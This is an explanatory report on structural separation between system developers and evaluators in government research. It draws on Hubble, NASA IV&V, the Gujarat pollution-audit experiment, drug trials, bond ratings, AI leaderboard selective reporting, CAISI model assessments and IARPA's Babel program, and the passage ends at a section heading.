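# Separating AI Developers from Evaluators in Government Research Programs

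## What does it mean to separate developers from evaluators?

Governments fund, buy and oversee weapons, spacecraft, software and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models that they did not build. Before they rely on a system, someone has to find out whether it works. The developer is the organisation or team that builds the system, and the evaluator is the person or body that tests it and reports on it. One company can be both. Structural separation is an arrangement of offices, contracts, money or law that keeps the evaluator from answering to the developer. US agencies have used it for decades in military and space programs, and several governments now run institutes that test AI models from private companies.

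### A mirror that passed its own test

The Hubble Space Telescope is a well-documented case of a builder checking its own work. NASA launched the telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that it would not focus. The investigating board's report, NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), traced the fault to an instrument that the Perkin-Elmer Corporation had used to make the telescope's 2.4-metre primary mirror. The instrument, called a reflective null corrector, was an assembly of two small mirrors and a lens that served as a template for the mirror's shape. Technicians reflected light from the primary mirror, polished wherever the pattern showed an error, and measured again. Because the instrument's lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, they polished the mirror precisely into the wrong shape, with an error ten times the tolerance.

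Perkin-Elmer then relied on the same instrument to verify the finished mirror. In *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, NASA's head of safety, Rodney, described final test data that looked "perfect". They had to look that way, because the mirror and the instrument shared the same error. Two other optical instruments did show the error, but Perkin-Elmer's staff attributed the discrepancies to flaws in those instruments. The board later calculated that both were accurate enough to detect an error of this size.

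The board described a division that worked in isolation, under heavy cost and schedule pressure, and trusted one instrument so firmly that it dismissed contrary data as noise. This explanation does not depend on anyone having lied. Some technical staff were deeply worried, but the board found no sign that they formally raised the matter outside the division. Perkin-Elmer's quality inspectors reported through the management of the project they were inspecting, and neither they nor NASA's inspectors knew the instrument existed until after it was assembled. NASA had accepted the plan to rely on a single test. It had also directed Perkin-Elmer to hire Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror using different techniques, but nobody used that mirror as a cross-check.

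A developer's report on its own system is hard to trust even when everyone involved is honest. An assumption that caused a flaw in the system may also have shaped the test, and a reader who sees only the report cannot tell whether it did.

### What testing and evaluating involve

Testing produces measurements. Evaluation means judging what they mean, usually by comparing expected with actual performance to inform a decision. Perkin-Elmer got good measurements from the two spare instruments but evaluated them badly. Practitioners call the two activities together test and evaluation, or T&E.

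*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the two phases into which the US Air Force has traditionally divided testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing and building a system, to help them find faults and to confirm that it meets its technical specifications. Operational testing comes later, with typical users in conditions as close as possible to real ones, to learn whether the system can do its job. An aircraft that fails the second phase goes back to the first. Developmental testers need to work closely with the engineers because their findings feed into the design, while operational testers have more reason to work separately because their findings bear on whether the armed forces should field the system.

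Governments also use a hybrid evaluator, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is run by a contractor and gives one or more agencies long-term technical advice. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), written for the research service of the US Congress, counted 41 centers sponsored by 12 agencies. Some are laboratories that develop technology themselves, while others analyse policy or help agencies specify and test complex systems. Federal rules let a center see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor could not see. In exchange, the center must avoid conflicts of interest and must not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

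### Three kinds of independence

NASA had reasons to rethink who checked its work well before Hubble failed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) reports that reviewers who examined the Shuttle program after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 learned that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also verified it. The inspector general says software developers have an "inherent conflict" in proving that their software works. John Mangus, an optics specialist on the Hubble panel, attributed the flaws in Hubble's mirror partly to the management climate that led to the Challenger accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws*.

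The program that grew out of those reviews began in 1993, and NASA runs it from Fairmont, West Virginia. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), verification means checking whether engineers are building a product to its specification, and validation means checking whether the product meets the user's needs. NASA relies on IEEE 1012, an engineering standard (current edition IEEE 2025), to define "independent." NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists three parameters of independence: technical, managerial and financial.

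Technical independence concerns people and tools. The evaluator's staff take no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. NASA's analysts write down that understanding at the start of a project and maintain it throughout. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), they then ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* recommends that evaluators also have their own test tools. Where that is impractical, they should run extra checks on any tool they share with the developer, so that a fault in the tool does not hide a fault in the product. Nobody ran such a check on Hubble's null corrector.

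Managerial independence means that the evaluator works under a separate chain of command and decides for itself what to examine, by what methods, on what schedule, and which problems to pursue. In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the two outside firms that checked the Space Shuttle's software and found that they had good technical independence but little of the other two kinds. A board within the program controlled which functions the firms could investigate, and their work concentrated on critical phases such as ascent and descent. In May 1992 a routine outside the critical category, which calculated engine firings for a rendezvous, failed to reach an answer in orbit and nearly forced the crew to abandon a satellite rescue. The committee could not know whether the firms would have caught the error, but it cited the incident as a reason to let them examine more of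 the software. NASA's present program has a different line of command. Goddard Space Flight Center, which manages missions of its own, administers the program, while the agency's safety office directs its technical work.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the evaluator's budget. The Shuttle program office funded the firms evaluating the Shuttle software, and it decided to eliminate their work because it believed the reduction in risk did not justify the expense. The work cost $3.2 million of the about $100 million spent each year on developing and assuring the software. The council's committee disagreed with the office, and NASA continued the work. The verification program now has a central budget, so a project manager cannot simply cancel an inconvenient review.

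A separate budget can still be too small. NASA's inspector general found that for fiscal year 2014 the agency identified 17 projects that needed independent verification but could fund it for only 13. About a third of the verification program's spending in the previous year had gone to buildings and administration. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires a project that qualifies but isn't funded to either pay for the service itself or obtain a formal waiver. Either outcome weakens the separation, because a project that pays becomes the evaluator's customer and a project with a waiver gets no independent review of its software.

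### Four degrees of separation

Evaluators can have more or less of each kind of independence. In a government program, one rough gauge is how far up the hierarchy the evaluator and the people responsible for development first share a superior.

Developers and evaluators are close when they are teams in the same program, because both answer to the same program manager. The firms that evaluated the Shuttle's software were in this position. Being separate companies from the developers gave them some protection, but the same office funded and directed both groups. An evaluator inside the developer's own company is even closer, and the National Academies' committee thought that a team reporting to the same managers as the developers could "only barely" count as independent.

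In a more separate arrangement, the evaluator belongs to another office in the same department. NASA's verification program works this way, as did the Navy's arrangement for its Trident submarines, in which one naval laboratory wrote software and a second laboratory checked it. The two sides have different managers and budgets, though a senior official above both can still overrule or reorganise them.

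An evaluator in another agency has a different agency head, a different budget and usually a different career ladder. The Hubble telescope had some oversight of this sort, but it did not help. Quality staff from a Defense Department contract-inspection service were assigned to the work at Perkin-Elmer, but they were not optical experts and concentrated mainly on safety.

Evaluators are most separate from developers when a law protects the evaluators' office, as it does for DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of US weapons. A law gives more protection than the other three arrangements because changing it requires the legislature, while an executive can change the others by memorandum.

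These degrees make most sense where the government itself runs or pays for the development. A private AI company that builds a model with its own money shares no manager with a government evaluator, so separation is easy to arrange and the harder problem is getting access. At any of the four degrees, an evaluator can still be captured, meaning that its work shifts towards serving the interests of the industry it tests or of its political superiors.

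### Five questions for any arrangement

An organisation chart leaves out much of what matters, so it helps to ask the same practical questions about every arrangement: who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, who controls publication of its findings, and what follows from a bad result. The table compares the Hubble mirror with NASA's later program for software.

| Question | Hubble's mirror, around 1981 | NASA's verification program |
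|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Perkin-Elmer proposed to test its own mirror, and NASA agreed | NASA policy names the program as sole provider unless officials approve another |
| Who pays it? | NASA, through the builder's contract | A central budget, or sometimes the project under review |
| What may it see? | Inspectors could not enter the room where staff assembled the instrument | Whatever access the evaluator's plan sets out, after coordination with the developer |
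| Who controls publication? | The division kept the contrary data to itself | The evaluator reports to the bodies that its plan lists |
| What follows from a bad result? | Staff explained it away | The evaluator tracks the problem and recommends whether to proceed |

The later program does better on every row. Its last answer is the weakest, because a recommendation leaves the decision to others and the project may close a problem that the evaluator raised. The Hubble board wanted quality inspectors to have more power than this, including clear authority to stop work while a quality problem remained unresolved and their own line to top management.

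Recent work on AI raises similar questions. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and meaning, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue over time. Their opening example is a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks), led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and was credited as a co-author, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed the tests but did not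 control the resources for running them never achieved more than partial independence. Twelve documented cases from one continent cannot establish a general law, but they show why outsiders learn little from the fact that an evaluator took part until they can also answer the other questions.

### What distance costs

The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that independent checking had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that simply having a capable checker present made developers more careful. But it also reported that the further a verification team was from the developers' daily work, the later its findings arrived. The committee's account gives no measurements to support this testimony, which was based on experience, but the delay is easy to explain. An evaluator down the corridor hears about a design change the same day, while one in another agency may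 have to request the documents, learn the system from them and send comments on a design that has since changed.

An evaluator who is separate from the developer may also know less about the work. The defense inspectors at Perkin-Elmer were independent of the builder but could not read the evidence that mattered. An evaluator close to the work knows more but is exposed to what the committee described as peer pressure and the unconscious approval of faulty group decisions. The committee called the Shuttle arrangement a compromise between independence and close teamwork, and judged it valuable while asking for more independence.

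Agencies try to reduce the trade-off. NASA brings in its evaluators no later than the system requirements review and has them attend the project's technical reviews, but they take direction and get most of their funding from outside the project. Agencies also use FFRDCs, outside bodies that can learn an agency's systems in depth because they work with it for decades. Gallo notes that federal rules also expect this long relationship to preserve the center's objectivity. That is hard for a center that depends on federal support, usually from a single agency.

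The delay caused by separate evaluation is a bigger problem for AI. The 2023 National Academies committee concluded that the Air Force's sharp separation between developmental and operational testing does not suit AI systems, because developers keep retraining them as conditions change and each new version needs testing again. A slow evaluation of an aircraft delays its entry into service, but a slow evaluation of a model that its developer updates every few weeks may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

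## Do evaluators report differently when the developer picks and pays them?

Separating evaluators from developers takes time and loses knowledge, so it matters whether the separation changes what evaluators report. Researchers have barely tested this in AI. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who picked and paid the pollution auditors at 233 factories and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

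### The Gujarat audit experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must hire and pay a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, sample the air and water leaving the plant, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and judging by the prices, many auditors probably skipped measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area studied, cost roughly 40,000.

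Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. Of the 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that fell under the private audit rules, they randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The researchers assigned each of the 233 a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate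 quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. About 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants were within the legal limit. The share reported by the auditors was 29 percentage points higher, so about 29% of their readings were false passes. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 points, to roughly 5%. These percentages count readings of single pollutants, about seven per plant, and the paper doesn't report what share of plants passed falsely. The figures for airborne particles from boiler stacks come closest to a count of plants. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the particle limit, while 59% of the back-checks were over it.

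Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The new system reduced the auditors' share to 39%, but only 14% of the back-checks at those plants fell in that range, so some auditors were still misreporting.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. When they compared each firm's readings under the two systems, those at plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, which means the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check.

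Plants also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because they discharged cleaner water. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the economists cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

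### Why nobody knows which reform worked

The 233 plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and the bonus a year later. No group of plants got just one of the reforms, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no back-checks could keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. An auditor who faced back-checks but still depended on plants for work would gain from a reputation for leniency.

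Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same moment, and something else may have changed then too. Auditors at plants under the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their clients. These findings concern checking and rewards for accuracy, and neither isolates the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, the part of the package closest to structural separation.

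The same team also tested a simpler remedy, sending more government inspectors. Their companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from plants where retired regulatory staff roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. The regulator cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The economists attributed this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

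They tentatively estimate that the audit reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also followed the reforms for only two years, and the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### Who pays for drug trials

Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own products. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered trials, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had favourable outcomes, against 50% of government-sponsored ones. Part of that gap may arise without bias, because companies have good reason to spend their money on drugs they expect to work. But a company can also make a drug look good by testing it against a weak competitor.

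*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) removed much of this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved. The average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations, so the sponsorship difference was about half as large.

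All of these trials were double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths that favoured their products. Most of the effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other norms in medicine were changing at the same time.

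Nobody assigned the funders at random, so hidden differences between the trials could explain part of the result. The evidence also comes from one branch of medicine, and mainly from antidepressants. But it points to a problem that replacing the evaluator would not solve. If the sponsor decides which trials are published, the published record can mislead even when every trial is sound. Oostrom also found a larger effect when comparing trials funded by different companies than when comparing against trials that no company funded, presumably because a rival has reason to want the drug to look weak.

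### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A bond rating is a judgment about how likely a borrower is to repay in the future, so it resembles an evaluation of AI risk more than a pollution reading does. The rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

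While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a higher rating. A general change in the bond market would not easily produce that pattern.

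Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P had been too harsh before, and the new ratings were more informative. Both findings could be true if being paid by issuers gave agencies both better information and a motive to please them. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers have to wait for defaults to check a rating's accuracy, and a single historical switch gives them only one episode to study.

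Charging investors for credit ratings may also bias them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that ratings can favour the positions an agency's investor clients already hold, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias.

### Selective reporting in AI rankings

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Developers do not choose the voters or write the questions, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some had a good deal of control over which scores the public saw. They could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false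 names, look at the results, and publish only the best. By the paper's count, Meta entered 27 such versions between January and March 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and Google entered ten.

This can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. Each measured score includes some error, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different result, and the highest of several scores probably belongs to a model that was lucky. If 27 equally good models have normally distributed errors, the best score will exceed the true one by about two standard errors on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

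In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputed how much this matters. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer free to choose could still have published the higher score. LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release.

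Much of this disagreement depends on how much the private versions differ in quality. If one really is better, private testing has helped the developer find it, which LMArena considers a benefit. Only the part of the score that comes from luck misleads readers. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

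A developer can also tune a model to please the voters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Meta acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the ranking, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private versions. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It still sends the results of private tests only to the developer, although Singh and colleagues had urged it to publish all of them.

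This kind of selection can happen without any intent to mislead. Embedding models convert text into numbers for uses such as search, and their scores depend on the wording of the instruction that comes with each text. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reran these models with many plausible instructions and found that most developers had reported a score above the median. A developer can produce this result by trying several wordings and keeping the one that works best.

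### The same model, measured twice

A more direct check is to compare a developer's score for a model with an outsider's. The research institute Epoch AI did this for the best models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch's own. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. One of the eight published scores came from a third party that the developer had endorsed. The other seven averaged about one percentage point higher than Epoch's, well within the error of two to three points on each measurement. The developers evidently did not invent their results on this test, but a comparison this small could miss a modest, consistent exaggeration.

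In one widely reported case, Epoch published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, even though OpenAI had paid it to create test problems. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's advanced mathematics benchmark. Epoch's own test the following April found about 10%. OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed, so the two figures may describe different versions of the model. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test, and that Epoch had not communicated clearly enough about the relationship.

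Two 2026 evaluations by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show more clearly where developers' accounts and outsiders' findings diverge. CAISI tested two Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so it did not depend on the developers for access. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading US models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set of tests, which CAISI had committed to before seeing the results. The table compares the model's scores in CAISI's tests with those of Opus 4.6, a model from the US company Anthropic.

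| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (not public) | Moving software between programming languages | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (partly private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated) | 46% |

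The two models score similarly on the science and mathematics tests but far apart on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI also reran GPQA Diamond and got the same score that DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek's report made its model look better through its choice of tests.

The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI reproduced the Chinese company Z.ai's scores on one science test and one mathematics test. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai reported no results on hacking ability, resistance to being hijacked by attackers, or safeguards against misuse. CAISI found that the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working software attacks.

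CAISI has interests of its own. NIST notes that the White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the US government would presumably welcome a finding that they lag behind American ones. CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, which limits how far it could steer the results, but the choice of tests could still have favored that finding.

These cases support only weak conclusions about AI. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation. Outsiders do a lot of testing after release, but developers often publish nothing to compare it with. Of the 248 post-release sources that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined on that subject, 211 came entirely from third parties and only 17 entirely from developers. Most of the comparisons above are also between a developer's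 test of its own model and an outsider's test. The Gujarat experiment instead compared outside auditors the plant had hired with outside auditors it had not, and no published study appears to have done the same for AI.

### What a back-checker could measure in AI

In Gujarat a back-checker could take another reading at the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Some AI tests can also be repeated by an evaluator with access to the model, as Epoch and CAISI did with GPQA Diamond, but the two sides still have to agree on the settings. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without them. It also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and computing budgets. A bonus scheme like Gujarat's would penalise an auditor for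 such differences even if both measurements were honest.

Many of the risks that worry governments have no agreed measure. There is no standard unit for how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or for how likely it is to deceive the people supervising it, and no legal limit like the one for particles in smoke. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. Another evaluator might reasonably have tested accuracy and reached a different view of the danger, and a third evaluator's opinion would not establish who was right. Bond analysts can check their judgments against later defaults, but nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a forecast of one was correct.

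This limits what AI policy can borrow from Gujarat. Only back-checks and accuracy bonuses have some separate evidence behind them, and both need an agreed measure. Random assignment and central payment do not need one, so they are easier to copy, but nobody has shown that they work by themselves. Some current proposals would use a form of central payment, with AI evaluators paid from a pooled fund. Random assignment would also be harder with a handful of leading AI developers than with 473 plants and several dozen audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would probably be the case with a complex AI system.

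Gujarat's plants also knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A developer that knows the test can similarly tune its model for it, as Meta did with its chatbot for the Arena. Registering tests in advance, as drug researchers now do, would make an unfavourable result harder to hide, though it would not prevent that kind of tuning. An evaluator could list the tests it plans to run on a model and later account for every one of them, even if experts disagree about what the results mean.

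## How do DARPA and IARPA keep testing apart from the teams they fund?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), funds it for the US intelligence agencies. Both pay companies and universities to attempt things that nobody can do yet, so at the start there is no finished product to judge. They measure progress with repeated tests, many of which they publish before choosing the research teams, and they usually give the testing to people outside those teams.

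### From solicitation to contract

A program manager in charge of a research problem issues a solicitation, a public document that describes the problem and invites proposals. For example, IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022) asked for software that identifies an author from the style of a text, and for software that disguises that style. The agencies use the term "performers" for the organisations that win contracts.

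Solicitations divide the work into parts, which DARPA usually calls "technical areas". HIATUS required each bidder to take on all three of its parts: representing an author's style as numbers, using those numbers to identify authors, and rewriting texts to hide who wrote them. In several DARPA programs, different teams take different areas, and testing can be a separate area.

The HIATUS solicitation described a first phase of 18 months and two optional phases of 12 months each. The government alone decides whether to pay for the optional phases, based on a team's performance and the government's own budget and priorities. Each phase had numerical targets. In the first, the software had to recognise 85% of an author's long documents while wrongly accepting no more than 10% of documents by other people. By the third phase, the targets were 90% and 1%, and the software also had to handle texts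 of only 20 to 30 words.

A separate team of government and contractor staff was to collect the test data, write the scoring software and score the funded teams at three milestones in each phase. It would also build its own systems from existing methods, so IARPA could see whether the targets were reasonable.

### Who may bid and who may test

Under the HIATUS rules, IARPA "generally prohibits" a contractor from working as a performer while also providing the agency with technical support, including testing. Bidders must disclose any testing they do or have done for IARPA. A bidder with a possible conflict of interest must explain how it will prevent "conflicting roles that might bias" its judgment. IARPA may reject a proposal that fails to disclose a conflict.

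The ban covers only work done at the same time, so a company that tests in one program could develop in a later one if IARPA accepts its disclosure. IARPA can also waive a conflict when it decides that doing so serves the government's interest.

Another rule bars many likely testers from bidding or joining a bidder's team. It covers FFRDCs and university affiliated research centers (UARCs), which are university units with a long-term relationship to a government sponsor. The reason given in the solicitation is their access to privileged information or government equipment. The exclusion also leaves IARPA with technically skilled organisations that can test the work because they do not compete for the research money.

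Developers and evaluators can come from the same university. A prospective bidder asked whether universities that host a UARC, such as the University of Maryland, could join an IARPA speech program called Babel using other staff. IARPA replied in *Babel BAA Questions* (2011) that they might be eligible, and explained in another answer that conflicts depend on the affiliations of the people on the project. Maryland's UARC, the Center for Advanced Study of Language, later helped test Babel.

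Maxwell, a researcher at that center, writes in *The Role of Test and Evaluation in Social and Behavioral Sciences* that the test teams it had worked on usually included NIST, one or more government laboratories, and a UARC. NIST has long experience running speech evaluations, and a UARC can call on academic specialists and staff with security clearances. Maxwell recommends that every test team include all three kinds of organisation, which would bring the center more work. Private companies also run tests. In MATERIAL, IARPA's program on searching foreign-language material in English, Tarragon Consulting designed and ran the part of the evaluation that used human judges.

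### Babel from first plan to final score

IARPA launched Babel in 2011 because intelligence analysts had large amounts of recorded speech in languages that few of them understood. The agency wanted software that could find a spoken keyword in those recordings, and methods for building it quickly for any new language.

The program manager, Mary Harper, first proposed five years of work. By May, the plan in *Babel* (Harper, 2011) had shrunk to four periods totalling 51 months. In each period, the teams would practise on several languages and then be tested on a surprise language. The minimum score stayed the same, but IARPA planned to give the teams less transcribed speech to learn from and less time to build a system.

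| Period | Practice languages | Share of speech transcribed | Time to build for surprise language | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (15 months) | 4 | 100% | 4 weeks | 0.3 |
| Second (12 months) | 5 | Up to 75% | 3 weeks | 0.3 |
| Third (12 months) | 6 | Up to 50% | 2 weeks | 0.3 |
| Fourth (12 months) | 7 | Up to 50% | 1 week | 0.3 |

The score, called the actual term-weighted value, penalises misses and false alarms. For each keyword, the scorers calculate the proportion of real occurrences that the software missed (*P*<sub>miss</sub>) and the rate at which it reported the word where nobody had said it (*P*<sub>FA</sub>). They multiply *P*<sub>FA</sub> by a weight, β, which sets how heavily a false alarm counts relative to a miss. The score is the average of 1 − (*P*<sub>miss</sub> + β*P*<sub>FA</sub>) over all the keywords. Perfect software scores 1, software that reports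 nothing scores 0, and software that raises too many false alarms scores below 0. A system that found 30% of the occurrences of every keyword, with no false alarms, would just reach Babel's minimum.

Even a formula like this depends on human choices. To calculate a false alarm rate, the scorers need to know how many chances the software had to raise a false alarm, and nobody can count those in continuous speech. For its earlier evaluation, NIST had assumed one chance per second in every language. Harper calls that figure arbitrary and notes that, in hindsight, the evaluation's designers would have preferred a simple rate such as false alarms per hour.

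The score is called "actual" because it is based on the threshold each team set in advance for how confident its software had to be before reporting a match. NIST's scoring program could also find the threshold that would have given the best result, but IARPA judged the teams on the one they had chosen. A team therefore couldn't look at several results and keep the best one, as some developers did on Chatbot Arena.

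IARPA split the testing among three organisations, as Rubino describes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*. The Maryland center checked the transcripts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center, prepared the data and built reference systems that showed what existing technology could do, which helped IARPA set meaningful thresholds. NIST developed the metric and ran the evaluations.

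The teams ran the tests on their own computers, within a time limit set by NIST, and sent the output to NIST for scoring. They received the data for the surprise language only when the evaluation began, and IARPA preferred languages that no team member spoke. IARPA let them use the web but banned all human help during the test, including crowdsourcing. Since the teams ran the software themselves, NIST could not tell from scoring the output whether a correct answer had come from human help.

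Vietnamese was the first surprise language in IARPA's Babel program. Fiscus and Chen's *Overview of the NIST Open Keyword Search 2013 Evaluation Workshop* reports that the four Babel teams had spent the previous 15 months working with four practice languages. NIST also made the Vietnamese data available to researchers outside the program, which let IARPA compare them with the teams it funded.

Rubino, who succeeded Harper and ran the program until it ended in 2016, concluded that the teams had proved that an effective keyword search could be built in one week. Maxwell adds that performance varied widely among the 25 languages, and that the program had money only for preliminary research into why. An agency wanting to use the technology on a new language would therefore struggle to predict how well it would work or what it would cost.

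### What happens to a team that misses

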